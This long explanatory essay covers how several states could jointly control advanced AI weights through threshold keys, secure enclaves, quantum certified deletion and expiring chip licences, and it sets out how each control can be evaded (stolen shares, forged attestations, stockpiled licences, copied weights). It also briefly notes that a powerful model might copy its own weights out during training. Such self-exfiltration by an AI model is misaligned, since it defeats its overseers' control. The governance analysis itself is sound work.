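Anyone could check on the election's public page that two trustees had uploaded their parts and one had not. The page would have looked the same if the third trustee had refused. IACR could explain what had happened because the trustee told his colleagues, and they had no reason to doubt him. Rival states would find it harder to establish why a part was missing. A government that wanted to halt a model without admitting it could report a broken machine, and a government whose machine really had broken might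 be accused of sabotage. The other states would not know whether to help with repairs or negotiate. They could agree that anyone who refuses must publish a signed statement saying so, but this would not identify a state that refused in silence.

A large training run would also be far more expensive to repeat than the election was. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the only copies of the resulting weights were encrypted under a nine-of-nine key, one mistake like the trustee's would destroy the investment. Each party could back up its share, but each backup would be another copy that could be stolen.

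When a rule requires fewer approvals than there are parties, each permanently lost share lowers the halting threshold by one. A six-of-nine key normally takes four refusals to block, but after one loss it takes three. After three losses, each of the six remaining parties has a veto, and after a fourth, the key can no longer be used. The parties therefore need to know how many shares still work. They can restore the agreed threshold by dealing new shares, but only while at least six holders can still cooperate.

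### Small coalitions and their price

A coalition that can block can also demand something in return for not blocking. Shamir wrote in 1979 that when a scheme depends on mutual consent, the veto each member has "can paralyze the activities of the group". He was describing suspicious individuals with conflicting interests, and the description fits states at least as well.

The danger is greatest when *h* is one. Any state could then refuse to sign until it received a trade concession, a larger share of the profits or a change in some unrelated dispute. Approval would require all nine signatures, and each party could hold out to be the last to sign. When *h* is four, approval requires only six signatures. If exactly four states refuse, a separate deal with any one of them supplies the sixth. This makes it harder for small groups to extract concessions, but it also makes an honest halt more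 fragile, because a developer's government can end it by winning over one worried state.

Forethought's division of equity would affect these negotiations. Four of the smaller founders could keep the weights locked while holding about 7.5% of the equity. A delay would cost them far less in profit than it would cost the US, so they would have less reason to give up their bargaining position. They would still lose access to the model during the delay, however, and they might fear retaliation from a much larger ally.

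The number of occasions for demands also depends on how often the parties sign. There is only one if they unlock the weights once, but there are 52 a year with a weekly licence, and the pressure to give in grows as more users come to depend on the model. A state will not necessarily abuse its position, but the other parties have no way to accept the refusals they consider sincere and override the rest.

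### Protection against theft and coercion

A high approval threshold forces a thief to obtain more shares, which is a benefit whether or not anyone wants to halt the model. One well-documented theft was from Ronin, a blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions) that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine computers, called validators, signed with their keys. Sky Mavis had set this threshold to cope with absences. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), it chose five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up.

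On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw funds. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team based in North Korea, and the keyholders of an advanced AI model would have to expect adversaries of this kind.

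The attacker obtained all five signatures after compromising one employee, according to the company's later account, Ronin's *Back to Building*. The employee's access let the attacker reach the four validators that Sky Mavis ran. The fifth belonged to another organisation, Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could use it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the last signature.

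Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight of nine signatures, as Fortune (2022) also reported. This reduced the halting threshold from five to two, so two slow validators could now hold up a withdrawal. The company then began adding validators, with a target of 21 within three months and a long-term goal of more than 100. In an early update, it blamed the theft on the small number of validators. Its later account points more to their lack of independence, since a single intrusion produced all five signatures. Adding keys would not have helped much if Sky Mavis had kept access to a majority of them. Similarly, if nine states all bought their key-storage devices from one supplier, a single flaw in those devices might expose all nine shares.

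As a further defence, Shamir described replacing all the shares regularly without changing the secret. The dealer chooses a new polynomial with the same value at zero. Shares from different polynomials don't combine, so a thief has to collect *t* shares between replacements. Regular replacement could restore some of the security that a group gives up by choosing a low approval threshold, but it wouldn't stop a thief who obtains enough shares at once, as at Ronin.

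The arithmetic is the same for coercion as for theft. A government that wants to force the use of the key must control *t* parties, and one that wants to prevent its use must control *h*. With nine parties, *t* and *h* always add up to ten. An eight-of-nine rule would make it very difficult to force an unwanted deployment, but a rival could stall the project by bribing two officials or disabling two offices. If the rival only wants to delay the project, this may be easier than stealing the model.

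### Arguments for low and high halting thresholds

The main argument for a low halting threshold is that wrongly blocking a safe model is easier to reverse than wrongly unlocking a dangerous one. If a few states block a safe model, the others can reassure them and unlock it next month, but once the parties unlock a dangerous model, they cannot take the plaintext weights back. The first states to notice a danger may also be a small minority. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that each of nine states independently recognises this, and refuses, with probability 0.4. The chance of a halt is then 0.99 if one refusal is enough, 0.93 if it takes two, 0.77 for three, 0.52 for four and 0.27 for five. The figure of 0.4 is invented, and states that share intelligence would tend to be right or wrong together. But if warnings are hard to recognise, a rule that requires half the parties to refuse will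 often fail to stop a dangerous model.

A low halting threshold also protects the smaller members of a group with one dominant state. Forethought wants the other founders to be able to stop the US from unlocking the model. With *h* at four, this takes four of the eight other founders, so the US can unlock the model if it wins the support of five. With *h* at two, the US would need seven.

Missed renewals, lost keys and demands for concessions are all reasons to set a high halting threshold. Another is that people may work around a key that fails too often. An operator who has lost several days' work because signatories were absent has a reason to keep an unencrypted copy of the weights, or to ask for standing permission to sign on someone else's behalf. Axie DAO gave such permission to cope with heavy traffic. An arrangement that formally lets two states halt a model may therefore be weaker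 in practice than one that requires four and that everybody follows.

A blocking coalition can also delay protective uses of the key, such as security updates. A wrongful halt therefore does less harm than a wrongful approval when the key is used to release a new model, but not in every use of the key.

Past cases offer little guidance on what the halting threshold should be. IACR raised its threshold from one trustee to two after losing a key, and Ronin lowered its threshold from five validators to two after a theft. Each was correcting the failure it had just suffered, not trying to let a minority stop something dangerous.

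States would probably do better to use several keys with different thresholds. Unlocking weights at a new site is rare, can usually wait and is hard to undo, so an eight-of-nine key could be worth its inconvenience. Weekly licences would need something closer to six of nine, and urgent security repairs perhaps five of nine. However, the parties would have to limit what each key can authorise. If five states can sign a software update that removes the enforcing device's check for the other signatures, those five can run the model whatever the other thresholds are.

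## Checking what refusal still stops once a model has been unlocked

A threshold determines who can block the next use of a key, but a developer who has unlocked a model may never need the key again. The parties therefore have to know where the readable weights go after an unlock, and when the developer would need their shares again.

### From storage to the chips

Suppose nine states hold shares, any six can use the key, and a data centre wants to run the model. The weights may fill a terabyte, so the states would not decrypt them directly. Instead, the developer encrypts the weights with an ordinary file key about 32 bytes long, and then encrypts the file key so that only the shared key can recover it. The weights go from storage to use in five steps:

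1. The data centre stores the encrypted file, which anyone can copy but nobody can read.
2. Six states each compute a partial result with their shares, and the results together give the data centre the file key.
3. A server uses the file key to decrypt the weights into its memory.
4. The server sends the weights to its GPUs, usually dividing them among many.
5. The GPUs use the weights to compute each answer.

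The shares matter only at step 2, where any four states can block the unlock. After that, the data centre can complete the remaining steps alone and repeat step 5 for as long as it has power, even if all nine states then refuse.

Unlocking the model also leaves behind the file key, which is easier to steal than the weights because it is only 32 bytes, compared with a terabyte of plaintext. The key opens any copy of the encrypted file, including copies that people guarded carelessly because they were encrypted. The developer needs a new file key for each version so that a stolen key can't open later ones. Anyone who obtained the shared key could still open later versions, which is another reason to combine partial results and never assemble that key.

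Some chips keep the weights encrypted even during steps 3 to 5. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects them in the server's memory, in GPU memory and on the links between the chips. This encryption stops the data centre's operator from reading the weights. But the hardware manages the keys and the states hold no shares of them, so the states cannot stop the model by withholding anything.

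### Training, internal use, public service and release

A later refusal has no effect on a training run in progress, because the weights have to be readable while they change. The staff can still stop the run easily. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that in a US government project, any worried member of the technical staff could trigger a pause through a designated colleague. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. A supermajority of the project's board would have to approve each further stage, such as the start of internal use. Like a low halting threshold, this makes it easier to stop than to continue, but it depends on the staff following the rules.

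A shared key could enforce part of such a scheme. Anyone can encrypt a file to the states' public key without approval, so the training program could encrypt every copy of the weights it saves. Six states would then have to agree before a stopped run could resume, as long as no readable copy survived. But their refusal might come too late if the model had already copied its weights to outside computers, which Hastings-Woodhouse warns a sufficiently powerful model could do before its training is complete.

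Once the developer's staff are using a finished model, refusal can keep it off new machines only if nobody copies the weights from the old ones. The states cannot undo a theft or take back research that the model has already helped with. They also cannot limit how the staff use the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a board could approve internal use for some purposes and not others, but decryption cannot enforce those limits, so staff who are given the model for safety research can also use it to build a stronger one.

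In a public service, customers receive answers while the weights stay in the data centre, so refusal has the same limited effect as it does during internal use. The operator can still end the service, but nobody can recall the answers, which may include software that customers have installed or text they have used to train other models.

Refusal has no effect once the weights are released, because every downloaded copy works as well as the original. Anyone with access to the readable weights at a single site could publish them without the vote that the states might expect to hold first. Unless something prevents copying, the states should assume that the first unlock might lead to a release.

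### Releasing the key only to approved software

One way to prevent copying is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the operator's software cannot read. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement in which the model's provider supplies the software and the encrypted weights, and a service releases the key only if the hardware and software pass this check. The operator can then run the model but cannot read it.

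States that share a key could each make the check themselves:

1. They agree on a program, inspect it and record its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave loads the program, creates a temporary key pair, and sends out the public half with its attestation.
3. Each willing state checks the attestation and encrypts its partial result so that only the enclave can read it.
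4. With six partial results, the enclave recovers the file key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

If one office made the check for everybody, whoever controlled that office could send the key elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its system does not protect against, along with flaws in the program that runs the model. Irregular, a security company that has written on the subject with Anthropic, explains that the model still runs on unencrypted weights inside the enclave, which is why such flaws matter. Attestation lets the states verify which program has access to the weights, but they must check for themselves that the program will not leak them.

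An enclave can also make the operator seek the states' approval again at each restart. A server's memory is lost when the power goes off, so if the approved program never saves the file key or the readable weights to disk, a restarted machine has only the encrypted file and needs six partial results again. Four objectors could then keep it from resuming.

This works well for a single machine, but in a large data centre some machine is always failing, and the operator will not want to contact six governments for every replacement. The program could let one enclave pass the file key to another after checking the second enclave's attestation. The service would then survive ordinary faults, but the objectors would get their halt only if every enclave with the file key went down at once, which an operator who expected a refusal would take care to prevent.

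### The Future of Life Institute's prototype

In the prototype built by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and Mithril Security, a start-up, refusal could stop a model without a restart. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a scenario in which a "custodian" leases a valuable model to a "borrower". The borrower runs the model on its own machines, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights.

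Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the enclave starts on the borrower's machine without a model, contacts the custodian's server and presents its attestation. The custodian checks the attestation and sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has not exceeded a set number of queries. In the demonstration, a user who reached the limit got no more answers until the custodian allowed more queries. The custodian could also end the service by shutting down its server, after which the enclave rejected every query.

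The enclave needed a fresh approval for each query, so the model stopped when the custodian stopped giving approvals, without an order to stop. Refusal could stop a model whose weights were already in memory because the attested program would not use them without permission.

The same design could serve several states if the program accepted an approval only with signatures from six of the nine. Any four could then end the service. Each state's server would have to sign automatically, since no official could read every query, and an objecting state would turn its server off. The prototype did not test this, because it had only one custodian. It was also small, running COVIDNet, a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, on an Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute said it was not necessarily ready for use, because ordinary processors are slow and certain attacks on the hardware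 still needed a remedy. Mithril Security has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, the software the prototype ran on, in favour of a system that supports GPUs.

### Enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Speed and memory are less of an obstacle now. The prototype used Intel's SGX, an early kind of enclave. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that such enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, while newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine running ordinary programs. Large cloud companies offer these, and the protection now extends to GPUs. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the developer Cohere uses them in a commercial service. For chips without built-in protection, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers connecting the chip to an enclave on an ordinary processor. This comes close to a goal OpenAI once set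 for the industry, that only authorised GPUs could decrypt a model's weights, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

Physical security has become the larger problem. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses two practical attacks from 2025 that let someone with physical access to a machine read what its enclave protects. On some chips, the attacker can also extract the key that signs attestations and use it to forge them. A state that checked a forged attestation might release its partial result to a machine that keeps nothing secret. A proper repair requires changing the chips, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

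Sakurai's own remedy is a certificate showing which organisation manages a machine, so that a remote user can insist on a machine in a well-guarded data centre. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The certificate protects against an outsider who passes off his own machine as the data centre's, but Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. States sharing a model may be worried about the organisation that manages the machines.

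### When the host state takes the machines

Forethought chose encryption as a defence against a US takeover of the project's data centres. Its success would depend on what the data centres contained when the US took them over.

If the founders held only encrypted files, the plan would work, because the US could not unlock anything unless five other founders agreed. If the model was already running on ordinary machines, the US would have the readable weights, and the other eight founders would achieve nothing by refusing.

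Enclaves would put the US between these two positions. Its technicians could not simply copy the weights, but they would have the machines, plenty of time and no guards to stop them. They could also keep using the model through its normal interface unless the program required regular approval from the other founders. Since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, the other founders would have to consider whether the US might compel a manufacturer to vouch for a false enclave.

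Under Forethought's plan, a government would be most tempted to defect just after the project had created AGI, which is also when the training machines would still hold the weights unencrypted. If those machines were in the US, the other founders might never get the protection of encryption. Training the model in another country would transfer this advantage from the US to the new host.

Forethought's other safeguard is the founders' kill switches. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants to isolate the training data centres from outside networks to prevent theft, which she notes rules out a remote shutdown device. In her design, even the president has to halt a run through a designated person in the project. A foreign leader's switch would also need either a connection into the site or someone inside it, and a host that had seized the site could cut the connection or remove the person.

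The best time to deal with an untrustworthy host is therefore before it receives the weights. In its security policy for deployments in other countries, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain environments, and it reviews deployments in advance. States that share a key could likewise decide, before each unlock, whether they would accept the host keeping the model permanently.

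### Re-encryption and the copies that remain

A change of membership raises a similar problem, because a state that leaves may keep its share. The remaining members can respond by encrypting the model again:

1. They create a new shared key, with no share for the departing state.
2. Six holders of the old key unlock the weights inside an enclave.
3. The enclave encrypts the weights with a new file key, which only the new shared key can recover.
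4. Every site replaces its old encrypted file with the new one.

The departing state's old share is then useless for any later version of the model. The current version is protected only if every site completes the fourth step, because six old shares can still open any copy of the old file that a site keeps.

No site can prove that it has deleted an ordinary file. Copying leaves the original unchanged and produces an equally good file, so a site can make a copy first and then do anything an honest site would do to show that it has deleted the original. Inspectors can watch a disk being shredded, but they cannot tell whether it held the only copy. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts an encrypted file, which can be copied before it is returned, with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up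 the contents.

More elaborate proofs have the same problem. The method in *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets a user prove, without revealing the weights, that he has altered a model as agreed, for instance to remove the influence of certain data. But he may still have the old model in an archive on his device, and *ZK-APEX* does not cover deleting it.

### Certified deletion

Quantum physics offers a way around this, because no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encodes each bit in a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, and prepares it in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the basis used to prepare it reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit.

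The sender uses some qubits, prepared in the first basis, to hide the message and others, prepared in the second, as checks. To delete the message, the receiver measures every qubit in the second basis and reports the results, which the sender compares with the check bits. The receiver does not know which qubits are checks until he gets the decryption key, so he cannot measure only the checks and leave the others untouched. If he cheats by measuring every qubit in the first basis, he has to guess each check bit. With 100 check bits and no errors allowed, his chance of passing would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

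*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) demonstrates the method in the laboratory with photons. But the receiver has to delete the encrypted message before getting the key. Broadbent and Islam note that someone with both could extract the plaintext without disturbing the quantum state, and then produce a convincing proof of deletion. A data centre that had already run a model could therefore pass the deletion test and still keep the weights.

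Certified deletion could still be useful for copies that nobody has unlocked, and for the shares themselves. In *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, Bartusek and Raizes (2024) construct quantum shares whose holders can prove to the dealer that they destroyed them. One of their schemes works for every monotone access structure. If the remaining shares do not form an approving coalition, the secret stays hidden even from someone who later collects all of them.

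A blocking coalition could make its refusal permanent by destroying its shares. If four of nine states did this under a six-of-nine rule, no threat or bribe could later get the model unlocked with that key. A departing member could also prove that it had not kept its share. Both uses work only if the states act before anyone has gathered enough shares to unlock the model.

The equipment for certified deletion is not ready. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) shows how the data's owner can use an ordinary computer, but the site that stores the data still needs a quantum computer and a memory that preserves the quantum state for as long as it stores the copy. *Practical quantum tokens* (2026) reports a record storage time of up to 18 hours in one optical system, and about two seconds at the frequencies superconducting quantum processors use.

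*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a significant inefficiency in existing certified-deletion schemes, which would be a serious problem for a terabyte of weights. The states could avoid it by encrypting the weights in the usual way and putting only the 32-byte file key into quantum form.

### Key leasing

A related technique, secure key leasing, lets an owner lend out a key as a quantum state and later verify its return. *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who lends Bob her signing key while she is on holiday and wants to be sure afterwards that he has not kept it. She could never know this with an ordinary key, but when Bob proves that he has returned a quantum key, he destroys the information he would need to keep using it.

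Xu and Takeuchi regard hardware errors as an obstacle to practical use. An owner who insists on a perfect return may reject an honest borrower whose qubits have picked up some noise, but if she forgives errors carelessly, she may let a dishonest borrower keep part of the key. In their example, the key has many parts, and each part decrypts its own copy of a one-bit message. A borrower who keeps a single part can then read every future message, and the owner forgives the missing part as an error. Their scheme spreads the message across the parts with a better code, so the owner can tolerate some noise without letting a dishonest borrower read future messages this way.

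Leasing a decryption key doesn't protect weights that the borrower has already decrypted. When a data centre returns the key, the owner knows that the centre can't decrypt new files, but the centre can still keep and copy the weights it has, because they are ordinary data. To get the model back, the owner would have to lend the model itself as a quantum state that the borrower could run but not copy. *Secure Software Leasing* (2020) defines a scheme of this kind for programs.

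Ananth and La Placa, who introduced the idea, also proved that such a scheme cannot work for every program, according to *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020). *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) states that the stronger goal of preventing copying altogether is also impossible for any program that a user can learn from its inputs and outputs. Neither result rules out leasing a neural network, since a general impossibility may rest on a few contrived programs. But the borrower would need a quantum computer large enough to run the whole model.

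Leasing suits signing keys better than decryption keys. A borrower who has returned a signing key may still have the permissions he signed with it, but unlike decrypted weights, those permissions can carry an expiry date. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of key, and its schemes require the owner to have only ordinary equipment.

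## Making permission expire unless it is renewed

In the Future of Life Institute's prototype, a running model stopped when its custodian stopped approving queries. A licence applies the same principle over a longer period. It permits a chip or a program to run for a limited time or a limited amount of computation, and an enforcing device stops the machine when the licence runs out. If six of nine states must sign each licence, any four can stop a running model by not signing the next one.

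Licences also change the result of a deadlock. Suppose five of the nine states want to keep running a model and four want to stop it. If they share only a decryption key, the model keeps running. Under a six-of-nine licence it stops, because the five are one signature short of the number needed to renew it.

Engineers call such a mechanism a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

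### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a dead man's switch for AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty such mechanisms, calls it the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and performs it only while it has an allowance:

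1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and does nothing.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for use only once.
3. The chip's owner collects the nonces and sends them to the authority that grants licences.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce, and the owner passes the licences back to the chip.
5. Each block checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence matches its own nonce, and then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
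6. The allowance falls by one with every operation. At zero the block stops until it receives a new licence.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day, the authority would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie's nonces have 128 bits, so even then the chance that a new nonce matches one in an old licence would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

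A block needs only the authority's public key to check signatures, and the manufacturer wires that key permanently into the circuit. The owner cannot substitute another key, and an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they perform, because a fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation. A laboratory with a focused ion beam can edit a single circuit, but unlocking each chip would require thousands of precise edits. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

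He chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a chip's owner can block any order to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The owner can also block a licence, but then the chip stops.

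Nine states could act as the authority without any change to the blocks. Six of them would combine partial results into one ordinary signature, which a block would check against one public key. The states could deal new shares with a different threshold, since the public key would stay the same. But they could not replace a stolen signing key on chips already in use. Petrie suggests a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. If every copy of the signing key were lost, the chips would never run again.

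No official could approve these licences by hand. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need a billion licences per renewal, or about 11,600 a second if they were renewed daily. The states could sign one short digest of all the nonces instead, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that the digest included its nonce. Either way, computers would sign automatically, and a state would refuse by switching off its computer or changing the computer's instructions.

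The switch controls chips but not the weights, so someone who copies a readable model onto chips that lack security blocks can run it without a licence. Petrie mentions licences that permit only particular weights, but leaves them to future work.

### Licences for one device and signatures for all

The embedded switch grew out of offline licensing, an earlier proposal for chips that stop working without an up-to-date digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each licence is a small file containing a serial number, the identity of one chip and the number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work) that the chip may run. The chip accepts only licences with a higher serial number than the last one it used. In Petrie's example,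 the licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, can enforce more detailed rules. Petrie and Aarne's group proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could require a time-limited licence for all use of the chip or only for particular actions, such as a very large training run. The licence might need signatures from any one of a set of governments, all of them or a majority. With nine governments, the halting thresholds would be nine, one and five respectively.

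The processor could also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if it doesn't receive one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, specifies that the required parties must authorise updates. Those who can block an update could therefore also halt the chips, though it might take three months.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a simpler scheme in which industrial AI hardware keeps running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. All three have to sign, so *h* = 1. Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability proved too weak. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

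| Design | Enforcing device | What one licence covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing (2024) | The chip's firmware | A number of clock cycles on one chip | One regulator, or a fraction such as two-thirds of several |
| Embedded off-switches (2025) | Thousands of blocks on the chip | A number of operations by one block | Left open |
| FlexHEG operating licences (2025) | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | General use or a particular action, for a set time | Any, all or a majority of a set of governments |
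| Buterin's weekly signatures (2025) | A trusted chip in each machine | Every device for one week | Three of three international bodies |

The most important difference is that Buterin's signatures work on every device, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all the others. He sees this as protection against favouritism. Governments could exempt their armed forces from a law that orders a shutdown, but they couldn't easily build an exemption into a signature that every chip accepts.

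Licences for individual devices make selective halts possible. Four of nine states could refuse licences for the data centre that runs a dangerous model while still signing for hospitals and weather forecasters. They could also refuse licences for every chip in a fifth state until it gave way in a trade dispute. With a universal signature, the four could stop that state's chips only by stopping their own. This makes abuse less tempting, but a state worried about one model may be unwilling to refuse its signature if that switches off everything else too. The world's AI chips would also stop by accident about seven times a year if each of Buterin's three bodies missed one signing in twenty.

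The universal design is also vulnerable to the reuse of old signatures. One signature for all devices cannot answer a fresh nonce from each of them, so a chip needs another way to recognise this week's signature. Numbering the signatures would not be enough, because a chip that had been off for twenty weeks could use the twenty signatures it had missed, one after another, to keep running during a halt. The chip would need a clock that its owner could neither reset nor cut off from power. The universal design does have the advantage that devices only need to receive the signature, without sending anything out. Petrie's blocks have to send out about ten kilobytes of nonces, and the operator of an isolated data centre might worry that other data could leave with them.

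### Choosing the renewal interval

The renewal interval sets the longest delay before a refusal takes effect. If a licence lasts seven days and four states turn against the model an hour after signing, the model can run for almost seven more days. If they turn against it an hour before the next signing, it stops within the hour.

States would not really wait until the last hour, because a failed signing would then stop the machine before anyone could try again. Suppose each licence lasts *L* days and the parties sign it *a* days before the previous one expires. A refusal just before a signing takes *a* days to halt the machine, and a refusal just afterwards takes *a* + *L* days. If the owner has also saved *s* unused licences, the longest delay is

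*a* + (*s* + 1)*L*.

With weekly licences, signed two days ahead, a refusal takes effect after two to nine days. Three saved licences raise the maximum to thirty.

The days in *a* give the parties time to repair a broken machine and sign again. They also give the operator warning that no new licence is coming, so he can save his work and move important services elsewhere. An operator who wants to evade the halt gets the same warning and can use it to copy the weights.

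One way to choose *L* is to calculate how much computation a machine could do after the refusal. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would pass the threshold in just under three days and reach 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in seven. A developer who received a weekly licence just before the states decided to refuse could therefore start a run after the refusal and pass the threshold before the licence expired. With a daily licence, he would get at most about a third of the way to the threshold.

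Shorter licences require more signings, and at each one a party might demand concessions or fail to sign. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends that licences last long enough, for example several days, for a broken network link to be restored before they expire. As a backup, the parties could send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices.

Memory also limits how short a licence can be. In the firmware design, the safest way to record used licences is with fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and the chip had a hundred, weekly licences would exhaust them in under two years. A newly designed chip could have more, and Petrie estimates that daily licences would need about 2,000 over five years.

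Owners who expect a refusal have a reason to stockpile licences. Petrie proposed in 2024 that regulators should issue new licences only after a chip had produced signed evidence that it had used the old ones. Nonces prevent owners from saving licence files for later, because nobody can sign a licence for a random number that a block has not generated yet. But each licence adds to the block's allowance, so an owner who obtained seven daily licences on Monday could run his chips until the following Monday. He might get them by claiming that his chips had restarted, since a restart resets the allowance to zero and he would then really need more. A maximum allowance, built into each block's counter, would prevent this stockpiling without requiring the states to judge such claims.

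### Signing ahead at the root key ceremonies

The internet has depended on expiring signatures of this kind since 2010. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its top level, the root, carries digital signatures so computers can detect forged answers. The American company Verisign makes these signatures with a working key that it changes regularly. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, holds a master key that signs the working keys. If the master key's signatures expired without replacement, computers that check them would reject the root's answers, and many websites would become unreachable.

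ICANN signs the working keys at a public ceremony in California or Virginia about every three months. Each site has seven outside volunteers who hold credentials for the device that stores the master key, and three have to take part. Five refusals would block a ceremony at one site, but ICANN could move it to the other. To halt the signing, ten of the fourteen volunteers would therefore have to refuse, five at each site, which is a suitably high threshold for a system that nobody wants to halt.

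ICANN planned a ceremony in California for 12 February 2020. The day before, staff found that a failed lock kept them from opening one of the safes that held the equipment. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place that weekend. The delay did not affect internet users, because the signatures in use were valid until the end of March and the ceremony was to produce the ones for April to June. In the notation above, *a* was about seven weeks and *L* about thirteen. If the root had depended on weekly signatures made on the day the old ones expired, the same lock failure would have broken part of the internet for several days.

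But if the volunteers had wanted a halt, it would have taken at least seven weeks, and up to twenty if they had changed their minds just after a ceremony. In April 2020 ICANN lengthened this delay. The pandemic had made travel difficult, so ICANN signed in one session for the three quarters from July 2020 to March 2021. A small staff ran the ceremony while volunteers watched from home, and some volunteers had sent ICANN the keys to their safe deposit boxes. If all fourteen volunteers had withdrawn their consent the next day, the signatures would have remained valid for about eleven months.

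States that license AI chips would also be tempted to sign further ahead before a holiday, an election or a war. Each extra week signed ahead protects the service against absences for another week, but it also delays any halt by a week. An agreement therefore needs a maximum for *a* + *L*, preferably one that the chips enforce, because the people at the ceremony will usually have good practical reasons to sign for longer.

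### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Diplomats have also written an arrangement in which refusing to renew a permission ends it. In July 2015, United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution provided for ending earlier UN sanctions on Iran. Some governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution.

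The drafters got around this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief instead of whether to end it. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of what it considered significant non-performance. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, and if it adopted none, the sanctions came back automatically. Any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that resolution, so the halting threshold for sanctions relief among the five permanent members was one.

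France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had had a veto. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also received four votes in favour. The European governments consider the sanctions to have returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

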